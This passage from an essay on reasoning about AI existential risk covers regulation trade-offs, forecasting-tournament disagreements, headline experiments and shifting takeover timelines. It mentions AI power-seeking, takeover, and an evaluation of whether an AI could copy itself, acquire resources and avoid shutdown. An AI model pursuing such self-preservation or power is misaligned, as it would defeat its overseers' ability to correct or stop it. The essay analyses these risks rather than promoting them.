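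or 1.5 percentage points. If it also cut a 10% risk from uncontrolled AI by a fifth, it would remove two points. The law would win by half a point, and almost any change to the figures could reverse that. A judge in this position should say that the known benefits and costs of the law will have to decide it.

Opponents of regulation would do better to argue that slowing down careful companies could let a less careful one take the lead. That company might build the system Carlsmith fears, in which case regulation would have raised the risk it was supposed to lower. This argument shares most of its steps with the case for regulation, so people who accept one can't dismiss the other as far-fetched.

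Marcus's argument is also a chain. He thinks frightening scenarios about a race with China alarm hawks in both countries, the hawks give AI companies more money and power, and this speeds up the race and leaves less for safety. Vice-President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, but Marcus offers no evidence that the scenario changed any budget.

### What changes people's minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert on AI put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their estimates were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. One participant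 later wrote that his group had barely argued, so the tournament may not have tested argument very well.

The following year, the Institute tried harder to find out why people disagreed, in a smaller study of 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even for that question, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

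Progress in AI's abilities and AI's effects on the economy mattered little to either side. The worried participants would have changed their minds mainly because of research on making AI safe, and the sceptics because of new lethal technologies or clear demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, so part of their disagreement is about timing.

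Ordinary readers' views are easier to change, at least a little. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in America and Britain. Headlines about existential danger made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which they still considered more serious. Because the headlines didn't set out a six-step argument, the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a weak step, or whether extra steps would have made the danger seem more or less likely.

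Superforecasters' low estimates are influential in these discussions, but their recent record on AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while experts underestimated it less. This should lower a judge's trust in superforecasters on questions like premise 1. It is weaker evidence about their judgment on premise 5, where they disagree with Carlsmith most and events haven't yet shown who is right.

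The METR study also influenced other people, whose reactions Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also lists many who remain unconvinced.

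Most of these new estimates are about when powerful AI will arrive, so they are relevant mainly to premise 1 and to how much time is left for the others. A judge who hears that superintelligence is a year away should ask the speaker for three more estimates: how likely it is to seek power that its makers didn't intend it to have, how likely anyone is to stop it after the first serious damage, and how much the proposal under discussion would change either probability.
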